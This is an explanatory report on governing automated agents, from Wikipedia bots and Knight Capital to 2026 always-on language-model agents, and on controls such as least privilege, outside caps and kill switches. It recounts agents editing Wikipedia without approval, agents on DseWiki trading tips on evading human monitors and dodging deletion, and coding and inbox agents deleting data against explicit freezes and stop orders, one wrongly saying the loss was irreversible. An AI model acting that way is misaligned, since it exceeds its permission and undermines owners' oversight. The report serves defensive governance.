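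Geiger and Halfaker were Wikipedia insiders who had each volunteered there for over ten years and worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it. Their method also relies on summaries written by the bots' own programmers, which can be wrong. But they published their code and samples, and readers can easily check their account of the redirects against the page histories. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that handled links between languages, and believed it had ended once Wikidata took over that work in 2013. The reanalysis is more convincing than the original study about how much conflict there was.

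Some bots did clash. FrescoBot simplified links that Mathbot kept rewriting in a longer form, and the two undid each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. The conflict probably went unnoticed because readers saw no difference. When an editor raised the problem, the developer fixed it.

A more harmful fight in July 2016 ended much sooner. A bug caused Cyberbot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept putting them back. They made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on a single article. Throughout, Cyberbot II labelled its deletions as rescuing sources in its edit summaries. Several editors complained, and the developer switched Cyberbot II off, fixed the bug and explained what had gone wrong.

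### Why checking afterwards was enough

A trial can easily miss a bot's mistakes. If a bot gets 1% of its edits wrong, there is about a 60% chance that a trial of 50 edits will show no mistakes. If the bot then edits 10,000 pages, it will make around 100 mistakes.

On Wikipedia this is usually acceptable, because an editor can restore the earlier version of a page from its history in seconds. The operator has to repair whatever others have not, so the approvals group can accept a bot after a short trial and rely on people to find the remaining faults. A payroll bot with the same error rate would have sent 100 wrong payments, and somebody would have to ask for the money back. Knight could not undo its trades either. When mistakes are this hard to reverse, most of the checking has to happen beforehand, which is slower and more expensive.

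Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it. Wikipedia has volunteers who follow particular articles or review new ones. Few companies could expect strangers to check their software's work for free.

Narrow tasks make it much easier for volunteers to check a bot's edits. If a bot approved to fix redirects starts changing dates of birth, an editor can see that something is wrong without reading its code or knowing the correct dates. If the bot were approved to "improve articles", the editor would have to research each change.

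### Language models and agents since 2025

English Wikipedia's editors have refused to give language models that kind of broad approval. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a new page without discussion if a model evidently wrote it and nobody reviewed it. The signs of such a page, quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, include references that don't exist and remarks addressed to the chatbot's user.

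On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had banned only new articles written from scratch. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) lists two exceptions, for suggesting copyedits to an editor's own writing and for help with translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that newer models made up fewer facts but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

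In early March, about two weeks before editors adopted the ban, an AI agent edited Wikipedia without approval. The agent's account, TomWikiAssist, ran on Anthropic's Claude and began adding material on AI safety and forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. On its blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent listed articles it had written on subjects such as "Scalable Oversight". Its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the articles, and no person approved its changes.

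Volunteers who review new articles recognized the style and flagged the account on 6 March. When they raised the issue, the agent disclosed what it was, and an administrator blocked it for running an unapproved bot. The speed limit was not a factor, because an agent can edit as slowly as a person. Some editors argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered agents, while others pointed out that the rule was written out of concern about speed and volume.

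One editor also tried a string of text meant to trigger Claude's safety features and make the agent stop. It worked the first time but failed about a week later, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The operator could not get around the block by changing the agent's code, because Wikipedia's own software enforces it. Blocked users can normally still write on their own discussion page, and the agent posted a complaint about the editors there before they removed that right too.

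On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had not identified itself, and it used home internet connections that hid where it was running. An administrator blocked it after it ignored warnings.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all were tests on pages that general readers don't see. But Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some were "potentially malicious" attempts to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites, which would have turned it into a confused deputy. An editor can reverse such an edit but can't undo a download that has already happened. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

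DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that is open to public editing like Wikipedia, fared worse. Agents made more than 15,000 edits there in about two months, according to research by a group called the Nightingale collective, reported by Fortune (2026). The agents, which the group attributed to OpenAI, used the pages to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so a regular reader would probably have spotted them quickly. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

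## Always-on language-model agents in 2026: how they run and what has gone wrong

Wikipedia's volunteers could catch unapproved agents because every edit was public. Most always-on agents work in private email accounts, calendars and company records, where often only the owner can notice a mistake. Many of these agents went on sale in 2026. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI, along with OpenClaw, a free program that people run themselves.

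### Waking, working and saving

"Always-on" describes how an agent seems to its user. In Anthropic's account, the agent wakes when an event arrives, completes a task, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. The company calls each stretch of work a run, and the transcript of messages and tool calls a session.

Cron sleeps too, but it stays in memory as a running process, which an agent doesn't have to do. Cloudflare calls its agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". Cloudflare's *Project Think* explains that when a request, an alarm or an email comes in, the platform wakes the agent, loads its saved state and hands it the event. Between events the agent uses no computing time. The language model starts each session with no record of the last one, so anything that carries over has to be in the data the agent saved.

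Anthropic divides the software around the model into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Unix mail servers in the 1980s had parts similar to the first two.

The event inbox is a list that collects messages from every source of work. In its simplest form, one small program writes each incoming event to a database table, and another reads the table and starts the agent. If the agent crashes, the event is still in the table. The inbox also tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates. Sendmail similarly queued messages on disk and retried failed deliveries.

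A timer wakes the agent at a set time, as cron would. The blog gu-log (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that wakes every 50 minutes, or about 29 times a day, to check whether anything needs doing, and usually nothing does. The agent therefore attends to any new matter within an hour, and waking up to do nothing costs far less than carrying out a task. A person writes cron's schedule, but an always-on agent can often set its own timers, such as a reminder to check on Thursday whether a supplier has replied.

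The other three parts also have older counterparts, but they now depend partly on a language model's judgment. Sendmail's queue is a kind of memory, in a format its programmer fixed. An agent writes notes in ordinary language and reads them in later sessions, so a wrong note can change what it does even though nobody has altered its code or settings.

A daemon runs under an account, and the operating system allows or refuses each action based on that account's permissions. An agent's credentials for each app limit it in the same way. Most agent products can also stop and ask a person, and often a model decides which actions are important enough to ask about.

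The agent's work reaches the user through the outbox. Cron emails a job's output to its owner, whatever it contains. An agent writes its own report, so the owner may not notice a mistake that the report leaves out.

### A day with an invoice agent

Suppose a design studio with eight employees uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent has its own account. It can read the mailbox where invoices arrive, enter bills in the accounting program and prepare payments at the bank. Only Nadia, the office manager, can release a payment or change a supplier's bank details.

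At 7:00 a timer wakes the agent. It finds two bills due on Friday, prepares both payments and asks Nadia to release them.

At 9:12 a printing company emails an invoice for $840. The mail service sends two notifications for the message, and the inbox discards the second so that the agent doesn't enter the bill twice. The agent finds the matching order, records the bill and goes back to sleep. An RPA bot could also do all this if the invoice had the layout the bot's developer expected.

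The next invoice, at 11:40, is harder because the photographer who sent it billed $2,640 and gave no order number. A bot would stop unless its developer had written a rule for this exception. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a quote from March for $2,400, but nothing to explain the extra $240. It asks Nadia about the difference, saves a note about the quote and the unanswered question, and ends the run.

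Nadia replies at 2:05 that she agreed to a rush fee by phone. Her reply is a new event and starts a new session, so the agent has to read its note to find out which invoice she means. If the note names the wrong photographer, the agent might approve the wrong invoice.

At 3:30 an email that appears to come from the printing company gives new bank details and asks for payment today. It could be a fraud, perhaps one worded to manipulate the agent. The agent's account doesn't have permission to change bank details, however the model interprets the message. The agent reports the request to Nadia and suggests that she phone the company on the number she already has.

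A last timer at 5:00 triggers a summary of the day. The agent has worked for perhaps 20 minutes in total, but its credentials were valid for all 24 hours, like those of the nightly backup.

### Whose access the products use

OpenClaw has the simplest arrangement. It runs with the permissions of the person who launched it, so it can read, change or delete anything on the computer that they can. Users then connect their email and other services. According to ClawBeat, early security problems in OpenClaw prompted add-ons such as NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which supplies guardrails.

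OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to see what the agent is doing. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can also work on the owner's laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". That description is little help to an administrator applying least privilege, who has to decide which permissions a dot needs.

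A personal dot works for one owner through the apps that person has connected. OpenAI is also testing specialist dots, which employers set up for a single job, such as procurement or invoice processing. Each specialist dot has its own identity and credentials. GSA made a similar distinction between attended bots, which logged in as an employee, and unattended bots, which had service accounts. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let companies manage specialist dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents.

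OpenAI introduced workspace agents in April. They belong to a team and can run on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack, the workplace chat program. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the data an agent can reach depends on its users' permissions in each connected system, the connections an administrator has allowed and how the agent logs in.

Anthropic sells several products of this kind. *Building Agents with Claude*, a guide from the consultancy HatchWorks, describes two. Cowork Scheduled Tasks repeat an office job every hour, day or week, with full access to the tools the user has connected. Claude Code Routines do the same for programming work, and can also start when another program calls them or when something changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. A third product, Claude Tag, joins a Slack channel. Noqta's *Claude Agent SDK* (2026) reports that everyone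 in the channel shares one Claude identity and memory, and that Claude can post unprompted.

| Agent | Whose access it uses | What it may do without a new request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The person who launched it | Anything that person can do, unless they restrict it |
| Personal dot | Its owner, through connected apps | Read those apps and look for useful work |
| Specialist dot | Its own identity and credentials | Work on one defined job |
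| Workspace agent | Depends on how its author sets up the login | Run on a schedule or answer requests in Slack |
| Cowork Scheduled Task | The user, through connected tools | Repeat a set job |
| Claude Tag | One identity for the whole channel | Post messages in the channel |

Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot are both always-on agents. ClawBeat finds that such products typically have dedicated computing resources, work inside users' accounts and start on a schedule or trigger, and that some can spend money. The vendors differ on whose identity an agent uses, how it gets approval for risky actions and who can read its logs.

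When people share an agent identity such as Claude Tag's, no one can tell from the log who asked for an action unless the log records it, as with any group account. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, points out a different limitation of personal agents. Suppose a vendor emails an office manager that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's agent may notice and tell the manager, but colleagues who planned to cancel some licenses before the old date won't hear about it unless the manager passes the message on. Reynar's company sells software for this problem, but the gap does follow from giving each agent one owner.

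### What an agent must ask about

When a dot has no assigned task, it searches its owner's apps for ways to help. During that time its connections are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a record. This restriction does not limit how much the dot reads, and an owner who has connected email, files and a calendar has given it access to much of their information.

The controls are more flexible once a dot has work to do. Users choose which apps to connect and what the agent may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Actions that could affect accounts or share information must also pass auto-review, in which a second model checks each action before it takes effect. If the second model judges an action unsafe, it blocks the action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop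 the agent.

Auto-review checks an action before the dot takes it, but an action that passes may go ahead without the owner seeing it. For some actions, the dot also waits for the owner's approval. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it only after he approved.

OpenAI's other products rely more on people. By default, workspace agents need human approval for any action that writes data, but the agent's author can change this. For connected apps in ChatGPT, administrators can choose among several levels of approval. The strictest makes ChatGPT ask before it even reads an app's information, a looser one allows reading but not changes, and an even looser one automatically approves "low-risk" changes. Frequent prompts give users a reason to prefer a looser level, much as Citigroup's traders learned to dismiss their warning box.

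OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model behind dots, describes how the company tested auto-review. OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 of these edited records for each of six kinds of problem, including unapproved spending and destructive actions. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often the reviewer blocked something. The reviewer generally did well, but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action.

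A long-running agent can also lose a permission halfway through a task. In 49 test episodes, OpenAI changed something during the work, such as revoking a permission or narrowing the job. Dots adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and run by the product's maker. An agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all 17 about one time in six.

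The results were worse when the agent did several tasks in a row and its limits changed without notice. It had to infer from business records and earlier decisions what it was allowed to do in each task. It went beyond the job at least once in 8.6% of trials with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. These violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none caused serious harm. If every extra task carried the same risk, the rate with ten would be about 16.5%, only a little lower than the actual rate. But an invoice agent could easily complete twelve tasks in a morning, and it keeps its memory for months.

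### Millions of users, and few counts of agents

Adoption figures are much poorer than those for federal office bots, which agencies counted once a year. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) that Codex, its programming agent, and ChatGPT for Work had reached "millions of people". This is a company's round number, and people can also use both products one request at a time, so it doesn't show how many have left an agent running. Dots went first to subscribers on two of the more expensive plans.

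Even so, agents have almost certainly spread faster than RPA did. O2 took about five years to reach 160 bots, and the whole US government had about 1,000 in 2021. If only 1% of two million users had set up a standing task, there would be 20,000 such tasks.

An agent needs only a description of the task in ordinary language, whereas an RPA bot needed a developer. Agents can also work out many exceptions by themselves, and they come inside chat or office products that people already pay for, with connections to their apps ready to switch on. Costs have also been falling, especially for long jobs. Anthropic found that switching from its model Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with a 40% saving on ordinary work.

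Always-on agents need some of the same upkeep that slowed RPA. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the experience of Every, which ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Staff had to watch the agents constantly, repair crashes and log them in again when their credentials expired. The company gave up and moved to Anthropic's hosted service. That is probably the sensible choice for most small firms, but it means many customers' agents now depend on one supplier's software.

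Because agents are easy to set up, people can also start using one without anyone else looking at it. GSA at least had a policy and a security team for its bots. The person who connects an agent to their own email may be the only one who knows what it can do.

### Three deletions

The best-known accidents so far involve agents that deleted data. Two were coding agents working for the person who had started them, so they were not strictly always-on, but they had the same kind of broad, standing access.

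In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming projects. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval. It nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent was able to do this because it did its development work with full access to the live data. Lemkin only found out afterwards. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data with Replit's ordinary rollback feature.

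Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures restrict the agent's access instead of relying on it to obey a freeze.

The second case, in February 2026, involved Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she agreed. It had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real one was so large that the agent ran out of room for its transcript and replaced the older parts with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent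 and shut it down there.

Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that cases like this happen because the control is in the same place as the program it is meant to control. An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to weigh, and it may disappear when the transcript gets too long. The inbox case supports both points. Yue's orders to wait and to stop were messages to the agent, which had permission to delete email throughout. The agent afterwards recorded her rule in its memory file, but this still left compliance up to the model. Giving it access to label messages but not delete them would have been safer, and enough for the job she gave it.

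Two months later, an agent running a Claude Opus model in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A single call to the cloud provider Railway removed both the database and its backups in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the agent had been doing a routine job on a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

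Crane's staff had created that token to manage web addresses, but it carried authority over everything the company kept at Railway. Like the backup administrator's extra rights, the unneeded permissions had caused no trouble until something used them. Much of the coverage quoted the agent's written confession that it had violated every principle it had been given. Models write such confessions on request, after the event, and Replit's agent had already shown that an agent can be very wrong about its own actions. The token's permissions are firmer evidence than the confession because anyone can check them.

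Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data and changed the call so that deletions take effect only after a delay, which gives customers time to reverse a mistake by an agent or an employee.

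## Which controls carry over to language-model agents

After agents deleted customers' data, Replit and Railway changed what programs could do on their systems instead of relying on better instructions to the model. Operators of earlier automation often made similar changes eventually. In most cases they already had some control in place, but it had not stopped the problem.

| Case | Permission held | Control that existed on paper | Why it did not act |
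|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler, about 1977 | Write to any file in its home directory | The operating system checked the compiler's license | The license also covered the billing file |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell 75,000 futures contracts at any price | Halts for the whole stock market | The Dow did not fall far enough to trigger one |
| Two Wikipedia bots, 2010–2012 | Edit almost any article | Volunteers could review every edit | Readers saw no difference, so nobody noticed the bots undoing each other's work |
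| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders with no firm-wide limit | A $2 million limit on the account that received the surplus trades | No program enforced it |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Sell a basket of shares with no hard limit on its total value | A warning above $100 million | The trader could dismiss it |
| GSA's office bots, 2020–2022 | Log in to systems with financial and personal data | Weekly log reviews | The reviewers had no access to the logs |
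| CrowdStrike's sensor, 2024 | Run in the Windows kernel | Staged rollout | It covered new code but not new detection rules |

In an article republished by O'Reilly, McCallum compares agents to rogue traders and expects companies to give agents broad reach and too little oversight. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, argues that AI doesn't need a literal circuit breaker but does need operational controls in place before something fails. The table mostly supports this, although a literal circuit breaker, a five-second trading pause in Chicago, probably helped end the flash crash.

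### An identity of its own

A bank's records show which account made a payment, regardless of whether a fixed script or a language model decided to make it. But these records are useful only if the agent has its own account.

Many agents log in under a person's account rather than their own. OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online logins, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that its members had reported private equity firms using AI assistants to examine possible acquisitions while logged in as the firms' partners. Members also reported insurers using agents to decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of these agents does something unauthorized, investigators cannot tell from the log whether the agent or the person did it. A separate account avoids this problem and lets the firm shut the agent out without locking out the employee.

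NIST wants to build on existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several that companies could combine.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth | Issue tokens that let the agent use a service within set limits |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm the identity of the user or agent that is logging in |
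| SPIFFE | Give a running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's accounts across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide access from rules about users, data and circumstances |
| Model Context Protocol | Connect the agent to outside tools, with OAuth controlling access |

Suppose Nadia, the office manager in the earlier example, uses OAuth to connect the invoice agent to the accounting program. She logs in to the program herself and approves a list of permitted actions. The agent then gets a token, which it sends with each request. It never receives her password, and she can cancel the token without changing the password.

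The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity. NIST's paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be temporary or fixed. For an always-on agent, a lasting account with short-lived credentials is probably better. If the invoice agent had a new identity each time it started, Nadia would find it hard to trace a mistake that began with a note the agent saved in March.

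Adoption of separate identities for agents is uneven. OpenAI's specialist dots have their own identities, while personal dots work through their owners' apps. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes personal credential sharing as common and warns that a business may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities.

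NIST's concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration of these standards as a planned project. The project's first phase will cover agents inside organizations, but not those from untrusted outside sources.

### Least privilege, with an expiry date

A file server can refuse a deletion regardless of why a program requested it. Least privilege therefore protects against bugs, misunderstood instructions and prompt injection, where the agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

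For agents, this control is usually a token that allows a few actions and soon expires. Many developers instead give an agent a permanent API key because that is the fastest way to get it working. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired an hour after Crane's staff created it, the agent probably could not have used it to delete the database.

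Expiring credentials would also suit the invoice agent, which woke six times in the day described earlier. With a new 15-minute token for each run, it would hold valid credentials for at most 90 minutes of that day instead of all 24 hours. Another program would need standing authority to issue the tokens, but it could be small and strict, like OpenSSH's monitor.

Newer standards allow narrower permissions. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify particular actions, whereas older tokens often granted a broad category of access. Transaction Tokens are meant to help reduce authority each time one agent passes work to another. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires a program to show that it holds a cryptographic key matching its token, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key.

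The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper lists privilege first among the risks. Enterprise Security Tech reports that in one of the paper's scenarios, a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while its actions look legitimate in the audit log.

Many organizations apparently lack the means to follow this advice. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* cites the company's own finding that 63% of organizations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents use their access. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from a high figure. Even a company with the right tools has to decide what access an agent needs. Booth and colleagues asked how to decide this when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions.

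### An inventory and a way to retire agents

Nobody can withdraw an agent's permissions without knowing that it exists. An inventory should list each agent's owner, its accounts, the systems it can reach and the date of its next review. These facts have little to do with how the agent makes decisions, so an inventory of office bots would list much the same ones. Enterprise Security Tech quotes the advice that "every agent should have a human owner", who approves its access and the risks it may take.

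To retire an agent, the owner has to close its account, cancel its tokens in each connected app, remove any timers it set for itself, and decide what to do with its saved notes. GSA's experience shows that people's access to a retired program also needs attention. Automatic expiry is a useful safeguard because owners forget or change jobs. An agent with access to a company's bank account should have a much shorter limit than the two years Wikipedia allows.

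SCIM can already remove accounts across several systems, and according to NIST, many suppliers are building registries of agents. Agents that employees run on their own computers are harder to track. The IT department may never learn that one exists, especially if the agent uses the employee's login.

### Limits outside the agent

A limit that is checked before an agent acts has to run outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it. For example, a bank that caps transfers at $5,000 a day will block a payment that would exceed the cap, whatever reason the agent gives for it.

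The broker Robinhood uses a limit of this kind. As LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains, a customer's AI agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds, and it has no access to the main portfolio. Robinhood treats the agent's trades as the customer's own decisions, so the customer bears the losses, but the separate account limits the money at risk.

Other companies sell more general controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls an agent's access while it runs, with optional hardware monitoring. There are no good figures on how many always-on agents run under firm outside limits, but in Kiteworks' survey, 55% of organizations could not isolate AI systems from the wider network.

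The value of an outside limit is easiest to see by estimating the loss without one:

**Loss ≤ rate of action × loss per action × (time to notice + time to stop)**

This gives a maximum if every figure is the worst case and an estimate if the figures are averages. An outside cap can stop the loss sooner.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, losing an average of about $115 per trade, or $10 million a minute. The exchange first called Knight at about 9:35, five minutes after the market opened. If Knight had disconnected its router then, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less because trading began more slowly. It lost about $410 million in the remaining 40 minutes, so faster detection alone would have saved it relatively little.

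Knight Capital's final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had built up. If a hard limit had capped those positions at $200 million, a 7% loss would have been about $14 million, however long staff took to find the fault.

The invoice agent is much slower. Suppose the studio stops requiring Nadia to release payments, and the agent can make ten payments an hour of up to $3,000 each. A fault begins just after 5:00 on Friday afternoon. Nadia notices at 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later, and needs half an hour to have the bank cut off the agent's access. The formula gives 10 × $3,000 × 64.5, or $1,935,000. If the studio's account holds only $150,000, the agent could empty it by 10:00 on Friday night.

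With the bank's cap of $5,000 a day, the agent could send at most $20,000 between Friday and Monday.

| | Knight's router | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of action | 1,480 trades a second | 10 payments an hour |
| Loss per action | $115 on average | $3,000 at most |
| Time to notice and stop | 45 minutes | 64.5 hours |
| Loss without an outside cap | $460 million | $150,000 (the whole balance) |
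| Cap | $200 million in positions | $5,000 a day |
| Loss with the cap | About $14 million | $20,000 at most |

The agent acts about 500,000 times more slowly than Knight Capital's order router, but it could still ruin the studio because nobody monitors it on weekends. A speed limit like the one Wikipedia sets for bots would be of little use unless someone checked the agent's work.

Some accidents, like the one at PocketOS, take only one action, so a limit on speed would make no difference to them. Railway's delay on deletions reduces the loss from each action instead.

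A cap can also delay legitimate payments. The studio may owe suppliers $12,000 on some days, and Nadia would have to release the payments above the cap herself. If she finds this annoying, she may raise the cap until it no longer protects much. She could base the cap on a few months of past payments and review it when the business grows. The bank also has to apply the cap to the total, because the agent could get past a limit on single payments by splitting a bill.

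### Approval by a person

Approval prompts also block an action before it happens, but they work only if the person reads them. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules for finance were not written for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated governance might be necessary.

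NIST calls the problem consent fatigue. It compares agents' prompts to an attack in which a criminal sends a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one. Similarly, people whose agents constantly ask for access may learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST doesn't give approval rates for agents, so the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. Citigroup's warning box is also indirect evidence, but it involved a professional with a lot of money at stake.

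Suppose the invoice agent asks Nadia for 40 approvals a day, and one request in 1,000 is wrong. She will see a bad one about every 25 working days. If she spends 30 seconds on each request, checking takes 20 minutes a day, about as long as the agent works. She will be tempted to approve requests without reading them, and nearly all of those approvals will be correct.

Some tools let an agent ask its user for more information, which can create a security problem because the agent may request a password. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to use this feature for sensitive information.

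A "flight plan" can reduce the number of prompts by letting the user approve a set of planned actions together. The user can also save approvals for the few actions that matter most. At the studio, Nadia might approve only payments above the cap and changes to suppliers' bank details. The bank should generate the confirmation from the actual payment, because the agent's own summary may repeat any mistake the agent made.

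### Staged rollout

If a company with 1,000 employees gives a new agent to ten of them first, the other 990 are safe from its early mistakes, whether those mistakes come from the model, the instructions or a broken connection to an app.

A company can also increase one agent's powers in stages. The invoice agent might begin by reading invoices and suggesting entries, then record bills, and much later send small payments. ASD (2026) advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and checks improve.

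A short trial can miss an agent's mistakes as easily as a Wikipedia bot's. If an agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, a trial needs about 300 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At three invoices a day, that takes 100 working days. The trial also has to resemble the real job, which Summer Yue's small test inbox did not.

Updates also need staging. If a supplier changes the model behind thousands of customers' agents on the same day, those agents may all start making the same mistake, much as computers running CrowdStrike's sensor failed together. A customer who can delay the change could first test the new model on old invoices whose correct handling is known.

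OpenAI offered dots first on its more expensive plans, which limited the number of early users, though it may have done so more because of revenue or computing capacity than safety.

### A kill switch and someone entitled to use it

A kill switch must work without the agent's cooperation, by revoking its credentials, preventing timers and new events from waking it, and canceling any actions still queued. Yue's message telling her agent to stop was not a kill switch, because the agent could carry on.

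In its July guidance, ASD (2026) listed the ability to interrupt or halt agents among the safeguards. Kiteworks found that 60% of organizations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Even if the true figure is much lower, many agents are running without a reliable way to stop them.

Somebody also needs the authority to use the switch. New Business reprints guidance that organizations should define responsibilities before connecting an agent to real systems, and should give the people responsible the power and incentive to intervene. Knight's staff had no clear rule for disconnecting the router. At the studio, Nadia should be able to stop the agent without first proving it is at fault, and someone else needs the same authority when she is on holiday.

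Stopping is easier in some jobs than others. Global Trading's *Building Barricades* notes that a trading system can usually stop trading and cancel its outstanding orders, whereas an aircraft's autopilot can't always stop as safely. The invoice agent is more like the trading system, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave staff with neither the old system nor the new one.

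A kill switch can also disrupt services that are working properly. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, warns that trading, settlement and risk systems may share infrastructure, so a blunt shutdown could stop far more than the dangerous program. For a narrower shutdown, an organization needs to know which systems depend on each other, who owns each service and which steps to take, and it needs to have tested those steps. Otherwise, operators may have to choose between leaving the dangerous program running and turning off services that many other people need.

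An organization should build switches that let staff disable one agent without affecting the others, and test them in advance. Separate accounts for each agent and an up-to-date inventory make this much easier. The organization should also decide how people will do an agent's essential work while it is off.

Breeden raised the possibility of a much broader switch, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She was concerned that agents might respond similarly to the same events and worsen price swings. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are jointly experimenting with simulations to study such herding.

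This is preparation for a future problem. Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, likewise wrote that autonomous trading systems interacting with one another were "not yet a reality". If such systems become common, a market-wide halt would avoid one danger of separate kill switches, which is that many firms could stop at once and leave the rest with few buyers, as happened in 2010.

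## Where the comparison with earlier automation fails

Caps, expiring credentials and kill switches work on language-model agents because they restrict a program's access regardless of how it makes decisions. But an agent can still do harm within well-chosen permissions, and more easily than a backup script or an office bot, because it picks its own steps and takes instructions from text.

### Actions nobody can list in advance

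OpenSSH's monitor checks each request against a short table that fixes even the order of requests. To write a similar table for the invoice agent, the design studio might start by listing the agent's tools. Suppose there are ten, such as searching the mailbox, entering a bill and sending an email. A job of six steps could then take a million forms (10 to the power of 6). Most of them make no sense, but nobody can pick out the sensible ones beforehand, because the right next step depends on what the agent has just found. For the photographer's invoice, the agent needed to search for an old quote and ask Nadia a question, and the next odd invoice will require different steps.

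The content of each action varies even more. A single permission to send email covers a polite question about $240, a promise to pay by Friday, and a copy of the supplier list. The studio could restrict the agent to known recipients, which would keep the list from strangers but would not stop the agent from making a promise the studio can't keep.

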